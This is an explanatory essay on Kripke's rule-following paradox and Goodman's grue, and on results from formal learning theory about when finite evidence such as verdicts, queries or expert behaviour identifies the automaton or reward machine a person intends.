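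Kripke has two objections to the claim that the woman means addition because she contains the three-state machine and not the one with 66 states. If "the machine" is the table, it is a set of marks or an abstract object, and someone has to interpret the marks or connect the object to her. If it is a physical device, it is finite and can break down. Suppose an adding device wears out after a million columns and rejects everything from then on. We could describe it as the three-state machine with a fault, or as a much larger automaton that has a counter running to a million and works perfectly. Both descriptions fit everything the device does, so we can't say it broke down unless we already know which table it was built to follow. Kripke says we find this out from the designer's intentions, but the sceptic's question is about intentions.

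Kripke extended this into an argument against functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by its role in a system of causes and effects, as a state of an automaton is defined by its transitions. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) reconstructs his largely unpublished views from the transcript of a 1984 lecture. *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (2012) presents them as following from the argument against dispositions.

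Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, replies that a small and natural addition to the standard account of what it is for a physical system to compute a function avoids Kripke's objection without circularity. The reply matters because scientists and engineers constantly describe devices by what they would do if nothing interfered. Its success depends on whether we can say what counts as interference without mentioning the function the device is meant to compute. This looks feasible for a calculator with a melted wire, but it is harder for a brain that runs out of memory, because the limit is part of the brain's normal construction.

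Hilary Putnam claimed, more radically, that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite automaton. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, argues that Putnam's argument fails but shows the need for a better account of implementation. An account on which a rock does not implement addition would still need a way to distinguish the worn-out adder from the perfect counter.

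### Simplicity

Kripke thinks we misunderstand the sceptic's challenge if we reply that addition is a simpler hypothesis than quaddition. Simplicity can help us choose between two hypotheses when we know what each of them claims, but it cannot supply a fact that makes one of them true. "She meant plus" and "she meant quus" compete only if there is such a fact about her, and the sceptic denies that there is.

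The state counts do not supply the fact either. Suppose a second clerk records answers as we do when both numbers are below 57, but otherwise writes 5 where we would write the sum and the sum where we would write 5. In that notation, checking quus takes three states and checking addition takes 66, as with the two gemologists' notebooks.

Crispin Wright adds the objection that the woman knows what she means by "plus" without inferring it from her past answers as the simplest function that fits them. A theory on which simplicity settles what she means would have to explain how she knows this. David Lewis gave simplicity a stronger role. He proposed that addition is a more natural thing to mean than quaddition, and that this is part of what makes it true that she means addition. This is the kind of answer Kripke demanded, and it depends on whether naturalness is objective, which a later section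 discusses.

### The sceptical solution

If every candidate fact fails, it seems that nobody means anything by any word. Kripke calls this conclusion intolerable. He offers a "sceptical solution" on Wittgenstein's behalf, modelled on Hume's appeal to habit. In it, he concedes that the fact the sceptic asks for does not exist and explains why we may still talk about meaning.

The explanation replaces truth conditions with assertibility conditions, the circumstances in which a community allows its members to make a claim. We may say "Jones means addition by 'plus'" when Jones's answers agree with ours often enough, especially in easy cases, and when his errors look like failed attempts at our procedure, as answering 5 to 68 + 57 would not. The practice is useful because we rely on one another's answers. Someone who buys five apples wants a grocer who counts as she does. These conditions don't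 apply to a person considered in isolation, who has nobody to agree with, and Kripke takes this to be Wittgenstein's reason for rejecting a private language.

Paul Boghossian objects that the sceptical solution relies on the kind of fact it rejects. If "Jones means addition" does not state a fact, it must have some other function, and there must then be correct and incorrect ways to use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the problem with the sentence "Let's write a fugue!" One rule allows Glenn to say it whenever he plans to write a fugue. Another allows him to say it when he plans a fugue before a certain date, or a novel after it. A fact of the rejected kind would have to make the ordinary rule the one in force.

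Appealing to the community does not avoid this problem. A community is also finite, and its members share limits and can share mistakes. Their agreement so far is consistent with their all meaning quus, if quus differs from plus only for numbers larger than any they have added. The solution does describe well how people decide whether someone else has understood, and a teacher judging the "+2" pupil does roughly what Kripke says. The objection is that this practice presupposes that the judges mean something by their own words.

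On George Wilson's reading of Kripke, the sceptic refutes only one picture of meaning facts, in which a speaker must first single out a property in thought and then attach a word to it. We can still believe in meaning facts if we give up that picture.

### Grasping a rule without interpreting it

Many philosophers think that Wittgenstein meant to dissolve the paradox rather than solve it. Just after stating the paradox in section 201, he says that it rests on a misunderstanding and that there is a way of grasping a rule "which is not an interpretation", shown in what we call obeying the rule or going against it. Verheggen recalls that the first critics accused Kripke of neglecting these lines. John McDowell based his 1984 reply on them. That year, Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker argued in *Scepticism, Rules and Language* that there is no gap between a rule and its applications that a further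 fact would have to bridge. On their view, part of understanding "+2" is knowing that 1002 follows 1000.

The Stanford Encyclopedia lays out Kripke's difficulty as three claims that cannot all be true:

1. Meaning plus by "plus" guides a speaker in using the word.
2. A speaker can interpret the state of meaning plus in more than one way.
3. Nothing that is open to several interpretations can guide anyone.

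McDowell rejects claim 2. He argues that a sign on paper needs interpreting but our understanding of it does not, because if everything in the mind needed interpreting, we would face an endless regress. This seems to be the right response to the quount argument, which depends on treating every piece of understanding as another uninterpreted formula.

This does not fully answer the sceptic, because someone can accept that understanding is not interpreting and still ask what makes a particular person's understanding an understanding of plus. McDowell regards that question as a symptom of the same confusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that the question arises simply from requiring the fact that settles this to pick out the right answers, with no assumption about interpretation. On Miller's account of guidance, a person who accepts a rule can act on it without a further step of inference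 because she has been trained in a practice of following such rules. He describes the training in terms that already involve meaning, so his account describes how rule-followers operate but does not build rule-following out of something simpler.

### Meaning as a basic fact

If no simpler account works, meaning addition may be a state of its own kind that we cannot explain in terms of behaviour, images or machinery. Kripke calls this move desperate because it leaves the nature of the state mysterious, and he doubts that any finite state of a finite mind could rule out a quus-like reading.

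Colin McGinn answers that Kripke assumes without argument that facts about meaning must reduce to other facts. Boghossian agrees that Kripke never shows anything wrong with irreducible facts, though he applies the idea to the content of thoughts and doubts that it is plausible for words. McGinn's reply meets the challenge as Kripke set it, since the sceptic allowed any kind of fact as an answer. But it does not explain why a person is in the plus state rather than the quus state, or how anyone could tell from outside. That may be acceptable to a reader who only wanted to know whether there is a fact about what the person means.

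Ginsborg looks for a position in between, explaining meaning by dispositions together with a basic sense that a response fits what came before. When a child who has learned "+2" says 1002 after 1000, the child takes this to be the appropriate thing to say without first grasping a rule that makes it appropriate. Ginsborg's critics reply that a pattern of responses that someone finds appropriate can still match more than one function, so the problem of distant numbers remains.

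### Better dispositional accounts

Simon Blackburn pointed out in 1984 that a wine glass has dispositions that cover more cases than anyone could test. It would break if struck on Alpha Centauri, although it could not survive the journey. Perhaps a person who adds small numbers is disposed in the same sense to add enormous ones. Boghossian argues that the cases differ, because we can imagine the glass on Alpha Centauri with its physical make-up unchanged, but to imagine the person adding numbers of unlimited length, we have to give her something like a brain the size of the universe. Such a brain would also let her beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but this does not show that she now has the potential to be world champion.

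Jared Warren (2020) concentrates on error. On his account, meaning addition consists in a stable disposition to give the sum in the great majority of normal situations, where "normal" means that the speaker is clear-headed and nothing is interfering with her thinking. Occasional slips are compatible with this, because their share of the answers shrinks as she does more sums. His critics ask what rules out her meaning some quus-like function and reliably getting it wrong in normal situations. They argue that a definition of "normal" that excludes this must already mention what she means.

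This criticism seems weaker against Warren than against the simple account. On his theory, to mean addition is to have a stable disposition to answer with the sum. His theory therefore rules out the possibility the critics describe, and they need an independent reason to think it real. The finitude problem is harder for him, because a speaker has no stable disposition about numbers she cannot read.

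Two accounts in Verheggen's volume try to fill that gap. Henry Jackman argues that the view Kripke attacks ties each word to its own disposition, and that we should instead assign meanings to all of a speaker's words together, in whatever way makes best sense of her as a whole. James Shaw, drawing on Wittgenstein's remarks about regularity, says that a speaker meant addition because addition is the most regular continuation of the good answers that she and other people have given. This resembles the appeal to simplicity, but Shaw offers regularity as part of what constitutes meaning, not as evidence for it. He means "regular" in its everyday sense, which matters because, as the gemologists example shows, a speaker of the grue language might find a different continuation regular.

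### Does one puzzle contain the other?

Kripke noticed the likeness to Goodman's problem. Hacking (1993), in *On Kripke's and Goodman's Uses of ‘Grue’*, starts from the passage in which Kripke uses "grue" to distinguish the two puzzles. Goodman asks why we should not predict that grass, which has been grue so far, will stay grue. Kripke takes Wittgenstein to ask how anyone can rule out that "green" used to mean grue, so that the word now applies to the sky and not to the grass. Yet Kripke also suspected that nobody could think seriously about Goodman's problem without considering Wittgenstein's. *Some oddities in Kripke's Wittgenstein on rules and private language* objects that Kripke calls Wittgenstein's problem radically original while drawing analogies with Goodman, Quine and Hume that look very much like identities.

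Kowalenko argues that both puzzles are instances of a third, Putnam's permutation argument. Suppose a language has two names, "Ann" and "Bob", and the predicate "tall", and only Ann is tall. If "Ann" instead refers to Bob, "Bob" refers to Ann, and "tall" applies only to Bob, then "Ann is tall" is still true and "Bob is tall" is still false. Putnam concluded that the truth of our sentences cannot determine what our words refer to. Kowalenko also shows that quus has a partner, quinus, just as grue has bleen. In this version, quus adds numbers below 57 and subtracts from 57 on, and quinus does the reverse. A person who starts with quus and quinus has to mention 57 to define plus.

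The two puzzles share a construction, but Goodman's riddle depends on two predictions that conflict, and a full permutation removes the conflict. Kowalenko discusses Sydney Shoemaker's point that if a grue-speaker's whole language differs from ours so thoroughly that green emeralds after *t* give her no reason to stop calling them "grue", then her "grue" is not Goodman's. In Goodman's riddle, the gemologists disagree about the next stone, and looking at it will prove one of them wrong. Kripke's puzzle doesn't need such a disagreement. Two people could give the same answers for their whole lives, and Kripke could still ask what made it true that both meant plus.

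Dorst connects the two puzzles by starting from Goodman's. He objects that measuring entrenchment presupposes that past speakers meant green and not grue. He then considers whether a person could rely on her own record, since she surely knows what she has been talking about. He replies that if, as Goodman claims, only their history of use separates the two predicates, then nothing could have made her use one and not the other in the first place, because two predicates must differ before they can have different histories. Dorst concludes that Goodman's riddle, as Goodman understood it, is a special case of Kripke's, so anyone who assumes that Kripke's is solved has already assumed an answer to the question about projection.

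Dorst himself doubts the premise. Goodman shows that someone can reinterpret any statement of the difference between "green" and "grue" so that it fits both, but this may show only that we cannot state the difference in words that resist reinterpretation. Dorst also allows that most philosophers, unlike Goodman, want a reason for projecting "green" as well as a way of sorting the predicates. For them the puzzles remain separate. If some fact made it true that people had meant green, Goodman would again have the record his theory needs, but that fact would not explain why a long record is a reason to expect the next emerald to be green.

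## When can finite evidence single out one rule?

Even if Kripke's sceptic is wrong and the person in charge of the delivery robot does want one particular rule, the robot has only finitely many of her verdicts, and infinitely many automata fit them. To find her rule, it needs an extra assumption or a better source of evidence. Learning theorists have proved what a learner can infer with several of these. The simplest is an assumed limit on the size of the automaton.

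### A limit on the number of states

If two automata with *m* and *n* states disagree about any trace, they disagree about one with at most *m* + *n* − 2 events. The proof pools the states of both machines and divides them into accepting and non-accepting states. (If this gives only one group, the machines agree about every trace.) It then works in rounds, separating two states in the same group whenever some event sends them to different groups. After *k* rounds, two states are still together exactly when every trace of at most *k* events gets the same verdict from both.

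The process ends at the first round that separates no states, because the next round would start from the same groups. Every earlier round adds at least one group. The process starts with two groups and cannot end with more than *m* + *n*, one for each state, so at most *m* + *n* − 2 rounds separate any states. If the two start states are ever separated, it happens within *m* + *n* − 2 rounds, and a trace of at most that length distinguishes the machines.

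Two rounds of splitting states into groups distinguish the automata for "coffee, then office" and "mail, then office". The mail automaton's states *v0*, *v1* and *v2* correspond to the coffee automaton's *u0*, *u1* and *u2*. The accepting states *u2* and *v2* start in their own group. The first round separates *u1* and *v1* from *u0* and *v0*, because *o* leads from *u1* and *v1* to an accepting state. The second round separates *u0* from *v0*, because *c* leads from *u0* to *u1* but leaves the mail automaton in *v0*. The trace *c o* therefore separates the two automata.

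Moore devised this sorting procedure to shrink a single automaton by merging the states that the procedure never separates. *On the Average Complexity of Moore's State Minimization Algorithm* gives the corresponding limit of *n* − 2 rounds for one machine with *n* states. Demaine, Eisenstat and colleagues (2011) note in *Remarks on Separating Words* that the more obvious method, running the two machines side by side, guarantees only a distinguishing trace of at most *mn* − 1 events, and that *m* + *n* − 2 is the best possible bound. *Minimal DFAs Witnessing Language Inequivalence* gives a pair of machines with four and five states whose shortest distinguishing trace has seven events.

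Now suppose the robot knows that the person's rule needs at most three states. If two such rules differ, they disagree on at least one trace of four events or fewer. There are 121 of these traces, so her verdicts on all of them determine the rule. Traces of up to three events would not be enough. One three-state automaton accepts traces with 2, 5, 8 and so on events, and another accepts traces with 2, 4, 6 and so on. They agree on every trace of up to three events but disagree on every trace of four.

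If the person chooses her examples well, she can get by with far fewer. By a new calculation, fourteen verdicts are enough for "coffee, then office":

- right: *c o*, *c c o*, *c m o*, *c o c*, *c o m*, *c o o*
- wrong: the empty trace, *c*, *m*, *o*, *m o*, *o o*, *c c*, *c m*

The verdicts on the empty trace, *c*, *o* and *c o* show that any automaton that fits them must be in three different states at the start, after *c* and after *c o*. The limit is three, so there are no other states, and the remaining ten verdicts show where each event leads from each state.

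Limiting the number of states lets finite evidence single out one rule because it excludes some distinctions in advance. Demaine and colleagues prove that no automaton with *n* states can separate a run of *n* − 1 identical events from one that is longer by the least common multiple of the numbers from 1 to *n*. For three states, the runs have two and eight events. A robot that assumes a three-state rule therefore assumes that it never matters whether it passes the mail room twice in a row or eight times. If the person wanted to forbid more than five passes, that assumption would be false. A higher limit is less likely to be false, but it requires more evidence. With ten states and three kinds of event, the verdicts that fix any rule cover all traces of up to 18 events, about 581 million in total.

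For reward machines, the guaranteed length is one event longer, *m* + *n* − 1, because they give rewards on transitions. This length is 202 events for the two-state coffee machine and the 201-state hundred-delivery machine, and the shortest log that separates them has exactly 202 events.

### Four green emeralds and five states

The number of states depends on the letters used to write the evidence, so the effect of limiting that number does too. The following example is new, but it uses only the state counts already worked out for grue.

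A gemologist knows that either all emeralds are green or all emeralds are grue(*t*) for some *t*. She also knows that the automaton for the true generalisation has at most five states. She has examined four emeralds, and all were green. This rules out grue(1) to grue(4), which all require a blue stone by step 4, but leaves "all green" and grue(5), grue(6) and so on. Over the letters *g* and *b*, the automaton for "all grue(*t*)" has *t* + 1 states, so the remaining grue automata each have at least six. The automaton for "all green" has two, so "all green" must be the true generalisation.

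The second gemologist, who writes *G* for grue(5) and *B* for bleen(5), records the same four stones as *G G G G*. In her notation, the state counts for "all green" and "all grue(5)" are swapped. "All grue(6)" becomes *G* four times, *B* once and *G* from then on, which takes seven states. With the same limit of five states, only "all grue(5)" remains.

| Generalisation | States in *g* and *b* | States in *G* and *B* |
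|---|---|---|
| All emeralds are green | 2 | 6 |
| All emeralds are grue(5) | 6 | 2 |
| All emeralds are grue(6) | 7 | 7 |
| All emeralds are grue(7) | 8 | 8 |

Each gemologist has reasoned correctly from the same stones, the same candidates and a limit of five states, but they expect different colours at step 5 because "at most five states" is a different claim in each notebook. Written in *g* and *b*, the claim is true if all emeralds are green and false if they are grue(5). Written in *G* and *B*, it is the other way round. Someone who knows that the limit holds in one of these alphabets therefore already knows something about the colour of the fifth stone.

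Changing the limit does not help. Any limit from two to five gives opposite answers in the two notebooks. With a limit of six or more, "all green" and "all grue(5)" remain possible in both notebooks, so the gemologists agree that they cannot tell yet. The choice of letters can also give any of the remaining candidates the fewest states. If a notebook uses grue(*t*) and bleen(*t*) for some *t* of 5 or more, "all grue(*t*)" needs two states and every other candidate that fits the four stones needs at least six.

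Some changes of notation, such as writing *x* for green and *y* for blue, leave every state count unchanged. The counts change when the new letter depends on something an automaton must remember, such as how many stones came before. The two labelling functions for the office that moves differ in this way, so a limit of a hundred states would allow "bring coffee to the office" under one and "bring coffee to door 12" under the other.

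Whether the evidence singles out one rule also depends on which rules are candidates. If the first gemologist allowed every automaton with at most five states, the one-state machine that accepts every notebook would fit her four stones just as well as "all green" does.

### Settling on a rule eventually

Without a limit on size, no finite set of verdicts singles out one rule. In *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967), E. Mark Gold proposed a weaker standard of success. A learner receives one example after another and names a rule after each. It identifies the right rule in the limit if, from some point on, it names that rule every time, even if it named other rules earlier.

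The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Basic Formal Definitions* defines a learner as a function δ that assigns a hypothesis to every finite sequence of observations. The learner converges to a hypothesis *H* by time *n* on an infinite sequence of observations if δ assigns *H* to the first *n*′ observations for every *n*′ ≥ *n*. It is reliable if it converges to the correct hypothesis on every infinite sequence that the background assumptions allow.

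Gold proved that one learner can identify every finite-state rule in this sense, provided that the examples eventually include every trace with its correct verdict. The learner lists all automata in order of their number of states, which is possible because there are only finitely many of each size. After each example, it names the first automaton on the list that fits all the examples so far. Only finitely many automata come before the first one that expresses the right rule, and each of them gives the wrong verdict on some trace. Once that trace appears among the examples, the learner eliminates that automaton for good. No example ever eliminates the right one, so after finitely many examples the learner settles on it.

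For "coffee, then office", the list contains 2 one-state automata, 256 two-state automata and 157,464 three-state automata. The fourteen verdicts above rule out every one of these that expresses a different rule, so the learner will name the right rule once its examples include those fourteen.

Gold's learner will not know that it has found the rule. A learner that knew the rule had at most three states could stop at this point and be certain, but Gold's learner, with the same evidence, still has larger automata on its list that also fit. The teacher never tells the learner that a guess is correct, as Shafer (2021) points out in *Language Identification in the Limit*, lecture notes that share the title of Gold's paper.

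No learner that has to cope with every finite-state rule can be sure, after finitely many examples, that it has found the right one. If it announces that it is certain of a rule, other finite-state rules still fit the same examples. Had the person wanted one of those, the learner would have made the same announcement and been wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) describes this with a phrase from William James, that "no bell tolls" when inquiry reaches the right answer.

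In the emerald example, whether the gemologist can become certain depends on which rule is true. Suppose again that the candidates are "all green" and every "all grue(*t*)". The encyclopedia calls a hypothesis verifiable if, whenever it is true, some finite set of observations eventually rules out all its rivals. If "all grue(5)" is true, the first blue stone appears at step 5 and rules out every other candidate, so she can be certain. If "all green" is true, she can never be certain, because some grue hypotheses remain after any number of green stones. "All green" is therefore refutable, since one blue stone would rule it out, but not verifiable.

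A gemologist who names "all green" until she sees a blue stone, then names the grue hypothesis that fits, is reliable for these candidates. The encyclopedia compares her with a second gemologist who always predicts that the next stone will be blue, naming grue(5) after four green stones, grue(6) after five, and so on. If all emeralds are green, the second gemologist never names the true generalisation. The argument doesn't depend on vocabulary, because a speaker of the grue language would agree that her strategy fails in that case.

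This result constrains behaviour only in the long run. A third gemologist would also be reliable if she named "all grue(5)" after four green stones, switched to "all green" after the fifth and followed the first gemologist's policy from then on. More generally, a learner can give any answers for its first million examples and still identify every finite-state rule, as long as it then uses Gold's method. So we can't use identification in the limit to decide what to expect of the next stone or the next delivery.

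The standard also covers hypotheses that no observation could refute. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, an ornithologist must decide whether all but finitely many swans are white or all but finitely many are black. Any finite sample of swans is consistent with both. But she can settle on the truth if she changes her mind whenever more than 70 per cent of the swans so far are of the other colour, because there are only finitely many exceptions. In general, a reliable learner exists if and only if each hypothesis is equivalent to a finite or countable list of refutable hypotheses joined by "or". "All but finitely many swans are white" meets this condition because it means "at most one swan is black, or at most two are, or at most three are", and so on.

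### Learning only from successes

Gold's positive result requires both successful and unsuccessful traces, labeled as such. He also proved that no learner shown only successful traces can identify every rule in a collection that contains all the finite sets of traces and at least one infinite set. The finite-state rules form such a collection.

Suppose a robot collects coffee (*c*), passes the mail room (*m*) some number of times, reaches the office (*o*) and stops. One rule accepts any number of passes, and the others accept no passes, at most one, at most two and so on. No learner can identify all of these rules from successes alone. If one could, it would eventually name "no passes" after seeing *c o* repeatedly, since *c o* is the only success under that rule. If it then began to see *c m o* as well, it would eventually name "at most one pass", and adding *c m m o* would eventually lead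 it to "at most two passes". If this continued forever, the learner would see every success under "any number of passes" and should settle on that rule, but it would instead change its answer infinitely often.

Verdicts block this construction. To teach "no passes" with verdicts, the teacher would at some point have to show *c m o* marked wrong, and could not later present it as a success. The gemologist's notebook works like a set of verdicts here, even though she records only what she sees, because an entry of "green" at step 5 also rules out blue at step 5.

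The proof orders the examples in response to the learner's guesses and requires the learner to succeed with every rule in the collection. A supervisor showing the robot good deliveries has no reason to choose such an order, and she may be teaching from a much smaller collection. A limit on the number of states, for instance, leaves only finitely many rules, and a learner can identify any rule in a finite collection from successes alone. It names a rule that fits the examples, avoiding any that accepts all the traces another fitting rule accepts and more. Once the examples have refuted every rule that rejects a true success, each remaining rule accepts every trace that the right one accepts, so the learner names the right one. But it may never be certain, since a kind of success it has never seen could still turn up.

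Johnson (2004) describes how cognitive scientists have used Gold's theorem to argue that, if nobody tells children which sentences are ungrammatical, something innate must stop them from settling on too permissive a grammar. Johnson notes that people disagree about what the theorem shows. It does show that a child could not learn every finite-state language from correct sentences presented in any order whatever. But a child only has to learn the kinds of language that people speak, from the sentences that people actually say, and the theorem leaves open what makes this possible.

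### Asking the teacher

A learner that can ask questions does much better. *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) proves that a learner can find any finite-state rule exactly if it can ask two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner asks whether a particular trace is right. In an equivalence query, it proposes a complete automaton, and the teacher either confirms it or supplies a trace that the automaton classifies wrongly.

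A later version of the algorithm would learn "coffee, then office" like this:

1. The learner asks about the empty trace, *c*, *m* and *o*. All are wrong, so it proposes the one-state automaton that rejects everything.
2. The teacher answers that *c o* is right.
3. Since *c o* is right and *o* alone is wrong, the right automaton must be in different states after *c* and at the start. From now on the learner tests each trace both as it stands and with *o* added.
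4. These tests reveal a third state, after *c o*, because *c o* is right already.
5. The learner tests where each event leads from each of the three states, fills in the table and proposes the three-state automaton. The teacher confirms it.

If the learner never repeats a question, this takes sixteen membership queries and two proposals. According to L* Search and Inference of Deterministic Finite Automata (2016), the time needed is polynomial in the number of states of the smallest correct automaton and logarithmic in the length of the teacher's longest counterexample.

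Membership queries alone cannot single out one rule, because infinitely many rules fit any finite set of answers. A learner with only equivalence queries could do so in principle, by proposing each automaton on Gold's list in turn until the teacher said yes. Angluin's learner also relies on this answer to know that it has finished.

The result depends on a teacher who never makes a mistake and can answer for every trace the learner might ask about, including traces the robot would never produce. The University of Oxford's *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* also assumes that the learner knows the alphabet from the start, so somebody has already chosen the labelling function.

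The equivalence query is even harder for the teacher to answer, because to confirm a proposal she has to know that it agrees with her rule on infinitely many traces. If she has her rule written down as an automaton, she can check this with the sorting procedure, but then she could have given the robot the automaton. If she can only judge deliveries one at a time, she can't be certain that a proposal is right unless she knows that her rule has at most some number of states, *m*. She can then check a proposed automaton with *n* states on every trace of up to *m* + *n* − 2 events. Without such a limit, she might test the proposal on a random sample of deliveries, which can show that mistakes are probably rare among deliveries like those. If she takes the sample from the first hundred, she won't find the difference between "coffee, then office" and the hundred-delivery rule.

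If a teacher can answer both kinds of question, the learner's vocabulary doesn't affect which rule it learns. If such a teacher taught the two gemologists the generalisation "all green", one would end up with a two-state automaton and the other with a six-state automaton, but both would expect green at step 5. Nobody can be such a teacher for real emeralds, because the gemologist cannot learn the fifth stone's colour before she examines it. The robot, however, can ask today about the hundred-and-first delivery, if the person in charge has a settled answer.

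## Which differences between rules can no amount of behaviour reveal?

The trace *c o* separates "coffee, then office" from "mail, then office", but in some buildings the robot can never produce it. Suppose the robot trains on a floor with a single corridor, which runs from the lobby, where it starts, past the coffee machine and then the mail room to the office. It cannot reach the office without passing both.

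On this floor, a robot that reaches the office has always passed both the coffee and the mail, so the coffee automaton and the mail automaton accept exactly the same attempts. No number of further attempts on this floor could distinguish the two rules. The hundred-delivery rule, however, can be distinguished from "coffee, then office" with a long enough log.

A finite check can establish that two rules will never differ in a given building. It runs both automata while keeping track of where the robot is. The corridor has 36 combinations of robot location, coffee automaton state and mail automaton state. By a new calculation, the robot can reach only ten of them, and in each of the ten either both automata accept or neither does. The two rules are therefore equivalent relative to this environment, meaning they give the same verdict on every trace the environment can produce.

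If someone opens a door between the coffee machine and the office, the robot can walk through it and produce *c o*, which only the coffee rule accepts. A door from the lobby to the mail room would allow *m o*, which only the mail rule accepts. Opening either door plays the same role as Goodman's time *t*, because all the evidence from before it fits both rules, and the rules conflict about what comes after. But the gemologist reaches *t* simply by waiting, whereas without a new door the robot could work in the corridor for ever and never meet a case that tests one rule against the other.

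Small changes to the job can also make the two rules give different results. If the robot keeps working after a delivery, it can go from the office back to the mail room and return, which gives the log *c m o m o*. The two-state reward machine for mail gives a reward on the fifth event, and the one for coffee does not. The person in charge could also show which rule is right by answering a question about *c o*, even though the robot cannot carry out that errand on this floor.

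A preference for small automata makes this problem worse. "Reach the office" is also equivalent to the coffee rule in the corridor, and it needs two states instead of three. A learner that picks the smallest consistent automaton will choose it, and will skip the coffee as soon as someone opens a door from the lobby to the mail room.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that several reward machines can encode the rewards of one environment, and that these machines may differ on event sequences the environment does not permit. Their algorithm looks for the smallest machine that fits, and they prove that, with long enough episodes, it almost surely converges to the best way of acting. The guarantee covers the environment where the learning takes place. In the corridor, a robot that simply heads for the office acts optimally under all three rules.

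### What an expert's behaviour settles

*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) works out what an observer can infer from watching an expert, without seeing verdicts or rewards. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. The expert's policy maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, so the expert takes every action some of the time and better actions more often. The observer knows the layout of the environment and the label on each place.

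The expert chooses actions by looking at two things, the place *s* and the current state *u* of the reward machine. The observer can see the place but not the machine state. What the observer can record is how the expert acts in each place after each sequence of labels, and this record is the prefix tree policy:

π_PTP(*a* | *s*, σ) = π(*a* | *s*, δ*(*u_I*, σ))

Here π is the expert's policy, σ is the sequence of labels so far, and δ*(*u_I*, σ) is the state the machine reaches from its initial state *u_I* after reading σ. The record covers only sequences the environment can produce.

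Suppose an expert courier passes the mail room in the original office, where the robot could move freely. She mostly turns towards the coffee machine if she has no coffee yet, and towards the office if she has some. Because she behaves differently in the same place, the two histories must have led to different machine states. Shehab and colleagues call such a pair of histories a negative example. Identical behaviour does not show that the machine states are the same, because two different states can produce the same behaviour.

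Two reward machines are policy-equivalent, relative to an environment and its labels, if the best policies for them give the same prefix tree policy. The observer can't tell policy-equivalent machines apart from the expert's behaviour. Machines that give the same rewards on the same sequences are always policy-equivalent, but so are some machines that give different rewards. For example, adding 1 to every reward in a task that never ends raises the value of every policy by the same amount, so the expert's behaviour doesn't change. In the corridor, the coffee and mail machines for a single delivery are also policy-equivalent.

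If the observer knows that the machine has at most *u*_max states, a record of depth |*S*| × *u*_max² is enough to identify the machine up to policy-equivalence. Here |*S*| is the number of places, and the depth of a record is the length of its longest label sequence.

In the proof, the true machine and a candidate machine run together as the expert moves around. There are at most |*S*| × *u*_max² combinations of a place and a state from each machine. A longer history must visit some combination twice, and cutting out the loop between the two visits leaves a shorter history that ends in the same combination. Suppose the candidate wrongly merges two long histories after which the expert behaves differently. With their loops removed, the histories still lead to different behaviour and the candidate still merges them, so the mistake shows up within the sufficient depth.

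The algorithm finds a machine using a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical constraints. Each variable stands for one possible arrow, such as "event *c* leads from state 1 to state 2". The constraints require each event to lead from each state to exactly one state, and each negative example to end in two different states. The algorithm tries machines with one state, then two, and so on until the solver finds a solution. It then copies the recorded behaviour onto the machine's states and calculates rewards that would make that behaviour optimal.

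An optional constraint requires the inferred rule to treat immediate repeats of an event as a single event. On a patrol task, this cut the number of negative examples from 168,341 to 7,264 and the solver's time from about seven seconds to under one. But it excludes rules such as "collect two coffees in a row", so it is safe only when the observer knows that the task doesn't depend on such repeats.

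The table lists the four test tasks. I calculated the guaranteed depths for this report from the formula, setting the limit to the true number of machine states.

| Task | Places | Machine states | Guaranteed depth | Depth used | Machines found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol four rooms in order | 16 | 4 | 256 | 6 | 6, all renamings of the true one |
| Patrol with a hallway between rooms | 9 | 4 | 144 | 9 | the true one, up to renaming |
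| Stack blocks in three configurations in order | 60 | 3 | 540 | 9 | 2, both renamings of the true one |
| Stack blocks while avoiding a bad configuration | 60 | 4 | 960 | 8 | more than 1,000 |

The depth that was enough in practice was far below the guaranteed depth, but it depended on the environment. In the hallway version, the patroller has to cross the hallway between rooms, so the shortest sequence that reaches the last machine state has five labels instead of three.

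In the last task, the robot gets a reward of 1 forever if it reaches configuration *a* and then *b* without passing through *d*. If it passes through *d*, it gets 0.2 once and then nothing. After either outcome no action can affect the rewards, so the expert acts at random, and a successful run then looks the same as a spoiled one. With a limit of four states, the solver finds more than a thousand consistent machines. With a limit of three, it finds only one, up to renaming, which uses the same state for both endings. That machine still predicts the expert's behaviour, but its final state doesn't show whether the task went well.

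These results assume that the observer knows the expert's exact probabilities. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025), the journal version of the work, extends them to demonstrations from an optimal policy and applies the method to a robotic arm and to data from experiments with mice. Applying it to the mice relies on the hypothesis that they behave optimally.

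### When the labels are unknown too

In their 2026 paper on raw state trajectories, Shehab and colleagues also remove the labels. The observer records how the expert acts in each place after each sequence of places, and the solver has to find a labelling function as well as a machine. Policy-equivalence now applies to pairs of a machine and a labelling. A minimal machine has the fewest states among the policy-equivalent ones, and the sufficient depth is still |*S*| × *u*_max².

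In one experiment, a robot in a sixteen-cell warehouse had to go back and forth between a pickup cell and a drop-off cell while avoiding four dangerous cells. From a record of depth 9, the method returned twelve solutions, all renamings of the true one. It gave the pickup cell, the drop-off cell and the dangerous cells labels of their own, and gave the other cells one shared label.

The method can recover a vocabulary despite the problem of grue, partly because it assumes that each place has one label, which never changes. This assumption excludes the labelling from the earlier example that followed the office to its new room after a hundred deliveries, unless the description of a place includes the count of deliveries. The observer is told what the places are, and a description of places can be as grue-like as a set of labels.

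The number of histories grows exponentially with depth, so recording them all soon becomes impractical. For the patrol task with unknown labels, a full record to depth 9 contained about 414 million negative examples and took up almost 25 gigabytes. Most of these examples rule out only candidates that shorter histories have already ruled out.

Shehab and colleagues therefore let the learner choose which histories to ask about. The learner starts from a shallow record and a sample of the machines that still fit it. It then looks for pairs of histories that about half of these machines send to the same state and the other half to different states. If the expert behaves differently after the two histories, the learner can rule out the machines that send both to the same state, about half the sample. It adds what it finds to the constraints, goes one step deeper and repeats.

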